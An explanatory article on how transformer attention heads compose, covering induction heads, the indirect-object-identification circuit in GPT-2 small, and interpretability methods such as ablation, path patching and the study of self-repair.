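An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the same text. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" once and "Mrs" appears again, the head raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token. It applies this rule to any pair of tokens, so after A B C A it favours B.

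### The circuit on A B C A

This example uses a vocabulary of three tokens. Each token is represented by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the token's own place and zeros elsewhere, so A is (1, 0, 0). The residual stream has two parts of three numbers each. The embedding puts a position's own token in one part and leaves the other at zero.

The first layer contains a previous-token head. At every position it attends to the position just before, whatever the tokens are, and its OV matrix copies the token it finds there into the empty part. After this layer, the stream holds:

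| Position | Own token | Previous token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (empty) |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | C | B |
| 4 | A | C |

The induction head in the second layer takes its query from a position's own token, $t_i$, and its key from the previous-token part, $p_j$. Let a match be worth 5 after the usual scaling:

$$s_{ij} = 5\; t_i \cdot p_j$$

At the last A, the scores for the four positions are 0, 5, 0 and 0. The softmax therefore gives position 2 a weight of $e^5/(e^5+3)$, or about 0.98, and each of the other positions about 0.007. The OV matrix copies the own-token part of what the head attends to, so the head's output is 0.98 B, 0.013 A and 0.007 C, and the model predicts B.

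Without the first layer, every key is empty and every score is 0, so the head gives each of the four positions an attention weight of 0.25. Two of those positions hold A, so the head's output is half A and only a quarter B.

The example assumes that the previous-token head writes nothing at position 1. A real head has to attend to something, and if it copied the first A onto itself, the induction head would split its attention between positions 1 and 2. A start token before the text avoids this by giving every real token a predecessor. Longer texts also need stronger matches. Among 1,000 positions, a single match worth 5 would get a weight of only 0.13, and it would have to be worth about 10.8 to reach 0.98.

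### How the first map sets the second

Let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the one-hot tokens. Apart from the empty first row, the previous-token parts are the rows of $A^1T$, so the induction head's scores are

$$S = 5\; T\,(A^1T)^{\top} = 5\; TT^{\top} (A^1)^{\top}$$

The table $TT^{\top}$ has a 1 wherever two positions hold the same token, and the first layer's map shifts those matches one position to the right. The earlier map thus enters the later one through the keys, inside the softmax, which makes this K-composition and a clear case of redirection. The effect is not proportional to the earlier weight. If the previous-token head put 0.6 on the previous position and the rest on a token from which it moved nothing, the match would have a score of 3 before the softmax, and the weight on B would fall only from 0.98 to 0.87.

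Multiplying the two attention maps is misleading here. The previous-token head writes only to the previous-token part, and the induction head copies only the own-token part, so the product of their OV matrices is zero and the route through both heads carries no content. Yet the last row of $A^2A^1$ has 0.987 on the first A and 0.007 on B, which wrongly suggests that nearly everything the last position received came from the first A. Rollout is no more useful, because it gives the four positions nearly equal weights, between 0.247 and 0.253.

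The first A determines where the head attends, so replacing it with D removes the match, and the head goes back to spreading its attention evenly. Replacing B with D leaves the attention where it was but changes the prediction to D, because B supplies what the head copies.

Elhage and colleagues draw the same lesson from the induction heads they found. An induction head's attention map is informative by itself, since it often shows which earlier token the model expects to recur, but a reader who doesn't account for K-composition would misunderstand what the previous-token head is for. They add that gradients can fail to reveal that head's role too. When a position has weight $a$, a small change in its score changes the weight by $a(1-a)$ times as much, which is 0.019 here, compared with 0.25 at a weight of one half. A gradient-based method may therefore give the first A little credit because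 the match is so strong.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of another version of the circuit in GPT-2, called "pointer-arithmetic". At the last A, an earlier head attends to the first A and copies its position, 1, into the current vector. The induction head shifts this forward by one and attends to position 2. This is Q-composition because the earlier head changes the query instead of the key, but it is still redirection. This version works only in models that store positions in the residual stream.

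### Why one layer is not enough

In a single layer, the key at B depends only on B and its position. The attention score between the query at the last A and the key at B therefore can't depend on which token came before B, which is the information an induction head needs.

A very large layer could get around this by packing the whole text into its weighted sums. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved how large it would have to be. Their task is to output, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. The proof turns a one-layer model into a way for two people to communicate:

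1. Alice has $k$ bits, and Bob has a number $i$ from 1 to $k$. Alice sends Bob one message, from which Bob must work out her $i$-th bit. Alice doesn't know $i$, so she has to send at least $k$ bits.
2. Together they write a text in which Alice's bits alternate with symbols chosen by Bob. Bob puts "?" before the $i$-th bit and 0 before each of the others, and adds a "?" at the end. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob's number is 2, the text is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. The token after the earlier "?" is the bit Bob needs, so a model that solves the task outputs it at the last position.
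3. In a one-layer model, what each token contributes to the last position depends only on that token, its position and the final "?". Alice can therefore add up the contributions of her own tokens without knowing Bob's, and send him the totals.
4. With $h$ heads, width $m$ and $p$ bits of precision, the totals take a constant times $hmp$ bits. Since Alice must send at least $k$ bits, $hmp$ has to grow in proportion to the length of the text, $n = 2k+1$.

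The argument fails for two layers because, after the first layer, the vector at each of Alice's bits can contain Bob's symbol from the previous position. Two layers can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width, and precision that grows only as $\log n$.

This result describes how the required model size grows with text length, and it doesn't rule out one-layer models of ordinary size on ordinary texts. A layer with 12 heads, width 768 and 16-bit numbers has $hmp \approx 147{,}000$, whereas the bound requires at most about 500 for a text of 1,000 tokens. Even if a one-layer solution exists, training might not find it, and the one-layer language models that Olsson and colleagues trained never developed induction heads.

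*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLPs are sufficient for induction. As in the example, the first layer in its construction uses only positions, and the second uses only the similarity of contents. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the result to heads that match any fixed number of preceding tokens instead of one.

### Finding the circuit in trained models

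Elhage and colleagues tested their two-layer model on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are useless. The induction heads attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current token, as the theory predicts. When there was no match, they attended to the start token, which served as an attention sink.

A second test used only the weights. Elhage and colleagues multiplied them out into two tables for each induction head, with a row and a column for every vocabulary token. One table shows how each current token affects attention to positions that follow each vocabulary token, and the other shows how attending to each token affects the score of each possible next token. In the A B C A example, both tables are multiples of the identity matrix. Real tables have billions of entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarised each table by its eigenvalues. A positive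 eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens reinforces itself, as matching and copying require. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both tables.

They had picked out these heads for their high K-composition, but a strong connection could equally well have had negative eigenvalues, so the test isn't circular. It isn't conclusive either. The matrix

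$$\begin{pmatrix}-1 & 3\\ -2 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet one of its tokens lowers its own score.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the description more directly in a replication published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Redwood replaced the attention scores of heads in two-layer models with idealised ones and measured how much of the performance lost by removing each head this recovered. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attention to the start token and to exact single-token matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The simple account therefore leaves out about a quarter of what the induction head's attention contributes.

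### The transition during training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They defined an induction head as a head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises the score of the token it attends to. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th.

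In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the start. Induction heads appeared during the same part of training, as did the errors they would cause. For example, the models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage from *Harry Potter* after "Mrs Dursley" had occurred twice.

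Things that happen together may share a cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models might learn to combine layers in general at this point, and that induction heads could be only one result. To test the connection, they changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at a position with the key before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma k_j + (1-\sigma)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. With $\sigma = 0$, the key at B in the example is the key of the first A, so the induction head no longer needs a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning they otherwise lacked, and two-layer models acquired it earlier. These results are better evidence about how the ability develops than results from removing heads from a finished model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that removing heads shows only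 that the finished model needs them.

Later work has narrowed down when and why the circuit forms. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a simple equation using batch size and context length predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. Formation also depends on how often pairs of tokens recur in the training text and how reliably the first token of a pair predicts the second. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces the training of a small model to 19 quantities. Three of them make up an induction head, and when only those three are trained, the head still emerges, slightly faster than in full training.

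Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time from their small models. In the models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. They considered the evidence only suggestive for small models with MLPs, and they did not run this test on their large models.

Their procedure set a head's output to zero but kept the intact model's attention maps, as Elhage and colleagues did in their test of virtual heads. It therefore hides a previous-token head's effect on where later heads attend. In the A B C A example, removing the previous-token head this way leaves the attention weight on B at 0.98. If the model recomputes its attention maps after the removal, the weight falls to 0.25.

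*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) makes better use of a similar procedure in a two-layer model trained on an in-context learning task. It keeps the second layer's attention maps and values but removes what the first layer's heads send directly to the output. Accuracy falls only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so by the end of training, the first layer's heads contribute to accuracy almost entirely through the second layer.

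### Matching by rhyme or meaning

Some induction heads match tokens that are merely similar. Olsson and colleagues found one in a 13-billion-parameter model that helps with translation. When a sentence is repeated in a second language, the head attends from the current word to the word in the first version that should be translated next. Another head handled lines such as "July lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. Both heads also copied random tokens.

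*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines such a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a poem, the head attends from "gleam", which had not occurred before, to the line break after "dream". The paper splits the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. The largest contribution pairs a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break. The looseness is entirely in the QK matrix, and the OV matrix works as it does in literal induction.

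In the worked example's terms, this replaces the table of identical tokens, $TT^{\top}$, with a table of similarities and changes nothing else. It still requires earlier attention, since the line break's position can hold the sound of "dream" only if an earlier head moved it there. Other heads match antonyms, the first items of different lists, or kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". Luger and colleagues found mostly literal copying in the early layers and looser matching in the middle ones. They caution that the usual induction score misses the looser kind because it counts only identical tokens.

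### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. The main challenge came from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025), which compared induction heads with function-vector heads. The output of function-vector heads represents the task that a prompt demonstrates. For instance, averaging this output over prompts that ask for antonyms gives a vector that can make the model produce antonyms without any examples.

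Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They identified induction heads by their attention on repeated random tokens. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, then inserted one head's average output for the task and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. The top 2% of heads on each measure had no overlap in seven models and 5% to 15% overlap in the other five. But the two measures were correlated, and function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

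They then replaced the outputs of up to 20% of heads with averages and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads. But when they left the top function-vector heads intact, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially when they left the top induction heads intact.

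Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use "in-context learning" to mean different things. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in loss between early and late tokens. By that measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt's results are therefore evidence against induction heads being the main cause of learning a task from examples, but not against their helping models predict later text better than earlier text.

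Their comparison also somewhat favours function-vector heads. They selected those heads for their effect on tasks similar to, but not the same as, the test tasks, and selected induction heads only for where they attend. A head that matches by meaning could score low for induction and still perform a version of it.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads of this sort. They distinguished token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy whole words that may span several tokens. To find the concept heads, they measured whether a head's output raised the probability of a word's second token before the model had produced the first. Removing the two kinds of head from Llama-2-7B had different effects:

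| Task | Without token induction heads | Without concept induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Largely unaffected | Accuracy falls |

When 32 token induction heads were removed, the model paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy. After a similar removal, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. These results suggest that induction does more than literal copying, but they come from copying and word-list tasks, so they don't establish that concept heads drive in-context learning generally.

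Concept heads attend to the last token of a word, where earlier layers tend to have assembled the word's meaning. They therefore seem to move content that had already come from other positions, unlike the induction head in the A B C A example. This would involve multiplication as well as redirection. Feucht and colleagues did not trace which earlier heads supplied the content.

Concept heads and function-vector heads do different jobs in translation. Transferring the concept heads' outputs from one prompt to another changed which word Llama-2-7B translated but not the output language, while transferring the function-vector heads' outputs changed only the language. Translation needs both, so evidence that one kind matters is not evidence that the other doesn't. In each of the two Llama models, the same head scored highest as both a concept head and a function-vector head, though the two scores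 were only weakly correlated overall.

Yin and Steinhardt found that in the Pythia models, induction heads emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads began with high induction scores, but no function-vector heads turned into induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

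More recent experiments suggest that the answer may differ between models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the removals while excluding heads that rank highly on both measures. Models that gained layers during training, or that run the same layers repeatedly, depended more on induction heads than a standard model did, even for learning from examples. Function-vector heads remained important in all of them. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) finds that some candidate function-vector heads work against the correct answer, so removing the whole group mixes opposing effects.

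The two mechanisms may also be parts of one circuit. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studies patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first, in Google's Gemma 2-2B. Adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86%. Removing seven heads that perform induction on abstract patterns lowered accuracy only to 65%, so the vector largely replaced their output by supplying the rule. Removing nine later heads that retrieve the answer lowered it to 13%, so the model still needs those heads to fetch the right token from the text.

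## Testing a connection by intervening on it

To test whether an earlier head caused a later one to attend where it did, experimenters change what the earlier head writes while the model runs, then check whether the later head's attention and the model's answer change. They need to intervene because neither a composition score nor an attention map shows this causal link.

### Ways to intervene

The bluntest method is ablation, which replaces a head's output with something that lacks the information the head computed for the current text. The replacement may be zeros (zero ablation), the head's average output over many texts (mean ablation) or its output on another text (resample ablation).

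Mean ablation, resampling and zero ablation can give different results for the same head. Suppose a head writes two numbers. The first is 10 for every text, and later layers rely on it. The second is 1 or −1, equally often, depending on which of two names comes first, and it gives the right name a lead of 2 in the model's scores. Mean ablation leaves the first number at 10 and sets the second to 0, which removes the lead. Resampling from a text with the names in the opposite order flips the second number's sign, so the right name trails by 2 and the head seems twice as important as it does under mean ablation. Zero ablation sets both numbers to 0. Later layers then receive an input that no text would produce, and the resulting damage may have nothing to do with names.

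Activation patching copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves one component's output, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's output with the saved one. If the model now predicts "Paris", the saved output was enough to change the predicted city.

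Whether a head looks important can depend on the direction of the patch. Suppose either of two heads can supply the answer on its own. Patching one head's good output into a failing run restores the answer, so each head looks important. Patching one head's bad output into a successful run changes nothing, because the other head still works, so neither looks important. If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed.

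An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to test a single route from an earlier head to, for example, a later head's queries:

1. Run the model on the original text and on a comparison text, and save every activation.
2. Run the original text again with the earlier head's output from the comparison text. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, but let the MLPs and normalisation respond.
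3. Save the queries that the later head would compute in this run.
4. Run the original text once more, replacing only those queries. Everything after them responds normally.

If the answer changes, the effect must have travelled from the earlier head to the later head's queries without passing through a third head, though it may have passed through MLPs. Choosing queries, keys or values in step 3 gives a separate causal test of Q-, K- or V-composition.

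Experimenters can also intervene on an attention map. Freezing the map isolates the effect of changes in the content a head moves, while inserting a changed map and keeping the original values isolates the effect of changes in where the head attends. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses a cruder intervention that makes some heads attend equally to every position available to them. This stops those heads from attending selectively but leaves their OV matrices working.

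Attention blocking stops one chosen position from attending to another. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, set the attention score between the two positions to minus infinity, as left-to-right models do for later positions. Information may already have passed between the positions in an earlier layer, so they block several consecutive layers at once.

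### What to compare and what to measure

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) breaks an ablation down into six choices. Experimenters choose the replacement value, the direction of the patch, the size of the units, whether to cut units or connections, which token positions to change, and whether to intervene on the proposed circuit or on everything outside it. No two of the earlier studies it surveys made the same six choices, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

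Experimenters must also choose how to measure an intervention's effect. For a prompt with two candidate names, a common measure is the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. In the task described below, GPT-2 small averages 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. An intervention that halved this difference would still leave odds of about 6 to 1, so a count of wrong answers could miss its effect. However, the logit difference doesn't capture the effect of a head that raises both names' scores equally, even if the model would predict "him" or "the" without that head.

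### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A simple rule that gives the right answer is to find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated prompts of this kind from 15 templates and found that the model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

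Their comparison prompts used the same templates with three different names, so that no name was repeated. They averaged each head's output over these prompts, separately for each template. An average over the original prompts would still have contained information that a name was repeated, and an average over all templates would have mixed different sentence structures.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using path patching from each head to the final scores to identify three name-mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. These heads attend to "Mary" from the final "to" with an average weight of 0.59, and they copy what they attend to. When the researchers passed a name's vector through these heads' OV matrices, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10,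 lower the score of the name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". They used path patching into the name movers' queries and identified four inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). When they patched the paths from all four heads at once, the name movers shifted attention towards the first "John". Only the queries had changed, so this is direct evidence that the inhibition heads redirect the name movers' attention.

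The inhibition heads attend mainly from the token "to" to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They don't attend to the first "John", so other heads must already have brought information about it to the second. Duplicate-token heads do this by attending from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first "John", and previous-token heads help them find it.

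| Earlier heads | Later heads | Composition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 previous-token heads | 4 induction heads | K | Marks "went" as the token after "John" |
| 3 duplicate-token and 4 induction heads | 4 inhibition heads | V for four heads, K for the other three | Supplies and strengthens a signal about the first "John" |
| 4 inhibition heads | 3 name movers | Q | Turns attention from "John" to "Mary" |

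This V-composition is a case of multiplication, but multiplying the maps wouldn't show that the model uses the information to avoid outputting "John".

The two negative name movers and eight backup heads bring the total to 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced every other head's output with its average, the logit difference was about 3.1, or 87% of the full model's. They left the MLPs intact, so the heads alone don't account for the 87%. When they removed all the MLPs after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name.

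### The signal from the inhibition heads

The inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the word "John" or to avoid the place where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated these possibilities by patching in the inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences. Some swapped the order of the two names, others changed which name was repeated, and others used unrelated names. The logit differences were:

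| Information about the repeated name | Original position | Opposite position |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position alone lowers the logit difference by 4.54, and reversing the name alone lowers it by 1.78. The heads send both kinds of information, but position has about two and a half times the effect. The position seems to be relative, because patching from sentences with longer openings, which moved both occurrences of "John" by the same amount, had no effect.

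The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with altered name positions caused at least 88% of the drop that patching the inhibition heads caused. Patching in their outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions caused less than 8% of that drop. The signal between these layers is therefore mostly a pointer to a position, which reduces the name movers' attention to that position.

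Merullo and colleagues could make a name mover avoid either name by intervening on a single direction. They also intervened one step earlier. Just before the inhibition heads, at the position of one of the names, they added or subtracted directions that duplicate-token head 3.0 writes. This also changed which name the mover avoided, while the same procedure with random heads or other components did not. In ordinary text, they found the inhibition heads most active in lists and other places where a repetition would be wrong.

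### Solving the task with fewer heads

A model can solve a simplified version of the task without any composition. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* trained tiny models on sequences of two different names, a repeat of one of them, and an end marker. At the marker, the model had to give the name that wasn't repeated. With six names, there were 60 possible sequences.

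A one-layer model with one head could only guess between the two names, but a one-layer model with two heads was always right. One head's output pointed mainly along the sum of the two names, and the other's pointed mainly along the right name minus the wrong one. Adding the two outputs roughly cancelled the wrong name. It helps that the names are always in the same places, because a model can add the first two names and subtract the third. Without position information, accuracy was only about 70%.

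A model with two layers of one head each used composition. Subtracting the first layer's output from the second head's queries lowered accuracy by about 100 percentage points, from its values by 93, and from its keys by 27. The paper's abstract attributes the composition mainly to queries and keys, but these figures suggest it relied mainly on queries and values, as in GPT-2 small's inhibition heads and name movers.

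The figures need some caution. An accuracy near zero is worse than guessing, so the subtraction must have pushed the model towards wrong answers as well as removing information. The models also trained on every sequence in the task, so their success doesn't show that the same solution would work on varied sentences. The experiment does show that correct answers on a name task are not evidence by themselves that later heads depend on earlier ones.

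### Recalling facts

The name task requires the model to find something already in the text, but completing "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple" requires a fact the text doesn't contain. Geva and colleagues studied how GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and the larger GPT-J recall such facts, using about 1,200 facts that each model completed correctly.

Blocking the final position from attending to the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the remaining words lowered that probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The final position thus seems to receive the relation, "is owned by", before information about the subject.

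By then, the vector at the subject's last token holds much more information about the subject than its name. Geva and colleagues applied the model's final matrix to this vector and measured what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".

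MLPs supply most of this information. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at that position lowered the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. Some of the damage could be indirect, because zeroing ten layers is a drastic change, but the same change to attention layers had a much smaller effect.

Later heads then select the answer. In 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention layer's output at the final position ranked the model's eventual answer above every other token. Blocking attention to the subject lowered that share to 30.2%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads weren't simply copying its most prominent token.

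Geva and colleagues also fed later attention layers the subject's vectors from early in the model, before the MLPs had added much. The heads then extracted the answer up to 50% less often. Later attention therefore depends on earlier processing, much of which happens in the MLPs.

Later work complicates this account. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) finds several separate mechanisms that are each insufficient alone but whose contributions add up to the right answer. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) applied three interventions to 17 models, and the interventions gave conflicting results.

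They first added noise to the subject's embedding so that the model was less likely to recall the fact, then restored parts of its normal state. In GPT and most Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs helped most. In Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs also helped a lot. They then started from a restored state and put the damaged output of one module back. The table gives the share of the restoration lost when they did this at the layers where each module's effect was most concentrated:

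| Model | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek model based on Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

This evidence suggests that attention hardly matters in Qwen. But when Choe and colleagues set the attention outputs of five consecutive early layers to zero, they damaged Qwen substantially. They prefer this last test because, they reason, information can get around a single damaged attention layer. They conclude that Qwen recalls facts more through early attention than through MLPs.

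The evidence doesn't settle whether early attention stores the fact. Early attention may be needed to assemble a subject's name from several tokens, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. Removing early attention also hurt Llama-3.2-3B's performance, so the pattern isn't confined to Qwen. The results show that we can't assume MLPs play the same role in other models as they do in GPT-2 XL, and that a single kind of intervention is weak evidence of where a fact is stored.

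### When later heads make up for a missing one

Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, although Wang and colleagues had expected it to ruin the model's performance. Other heads took over, including eight backup name movers that had contributed little before. One negative name mover, head 10.7, began to push the output toward the correct name.

This is self-repair, and it can make an important head look dispensable. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing two quantities. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the correct token without going through any later component. If nothing compensates, removing the head should lower the score by that amount:

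$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\,\text{score} - \Delta\,\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 directly but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

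Part of it is a side effect of normalisation. Removing a head often shortens the final vector, and normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, the score changes by

$$\Delta\,\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\,\text{direct effect}$$

If the original score is 15 and the original divisor is only 2% larger than the new one, removing a direct effect of 0.5 changes the score by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. The score falls by less than half of the direct effect, even though no later component has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, and they treat this figure as a rough guide.

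Later components also respond when a head is removed. If an MLP normally cancels 0.7 of every 1.0 that a head adds, removing the head also removes the cancellation, and the score falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) finds something similar in the name circuit, where the two negative name movers account for 39% of the self-repair. Name movers normally draw the negative heads' attention towards names and the backup heads' attention away from them. Removing the name movers reverses both effects, so self-repair in this circuit is also a case of redirection.

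A large direct effect with a small ablation effect is the main sign of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing normalisation or using path patching, and avoiding zero ablation, which tends to change the vector's length most. Freezing later components doesn't reveal one true importance for the head, because the direct effect measures what the head contributed in the intact model, while ablation measures how well the model performs without it.

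Backup heads also make it hard to tell whether a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup or negative heads, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. But the smaller circuit failed when they removed the name movers, while the full model still worked without them.

They therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still agreed. Their 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. So the circuit recovers most of the behaviour under normal conditions but leaves out parts that can matter when others are removed.

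### Circuits that fit only some prompts

An explanation based on 15 templates may fail on the sixteenth. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict a failure. If the model avoids whichever name is repeated, repeating both should confuse it. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and compared it with an inserted sentence about John:

| Prompt | Logit difference | Preferred the wrong name |
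|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the wrong name | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the right name | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control rules out the extra sentence itself as the cause. The prediction was right, which supports the idea that the model relies on detecting duplicates, but the model still ranked the right name higher about three quarters of the time. The inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which never happened with the original prompts, and the circuit doesn't explain how the model usually gets the right answer anyway.

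A head's label may also hold only for the prompts tested. The induction heads in this circuit mainly supply a position signal, although elsewhere they copy tokens. Rushing and Nanda note that some "backup" name movers also move names in ordinary text when no other head has been removed, so "backup" describes their role only on these prompts. Researchers can check for this by repeating the interventions on prompts with different wording and structure, since a high score on more examples from the same templates would not reveal the problem.

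### Patches that open a dormant route

Replacing a head's entire output is imprecise if only one direction in it matters. Many researchers therefore patch a single direction, often one trained to produce the largest possible change in the answer. Such a patch can change the answer by making the model do something it doesn't normally do.

Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that returns its input. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The output doesn't use the first number, and the second is always 0, so only the third passes $x$ to the output.

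Suppose the input is 1 and we patch from a run with input 3. The hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). If we patch only the direction halfway between the first two numbers, the result is (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$, the same as in the run with input 3. The patch produces this output without changing the third number, which normally carries the signal. Instead, the difference in the first number between the two runs causes the patch to change the second number, which is normally 0.

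They found the same thing in the name task. They searched for a direction in the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the circuit, and patched that direction between sentences that had the names in opposite orders. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

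| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part later layers can't read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Direction that most shifts the name movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |

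The trained direction in the MLP appears to carry nearly half the signal, yet patching the whole MLP slightly improves the model's performance. Removing the part of the direction that doesn't influence later layers also eliminates most of the effect, though it should make no difference if the direction really carried the signal. Makelov and colleagues recommend both checks, and also testing whether the patch produces activations outside their normal range.

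Their interpretation is disputed, and they acknowledge that the distinction in the three-number network depends on the choice of axes, since a suitable rotation turns the "dormant" route into the ordinary one. They argue that this objection is weaker for a real MLP, because the rotation would have to mix its units with the residual stream.

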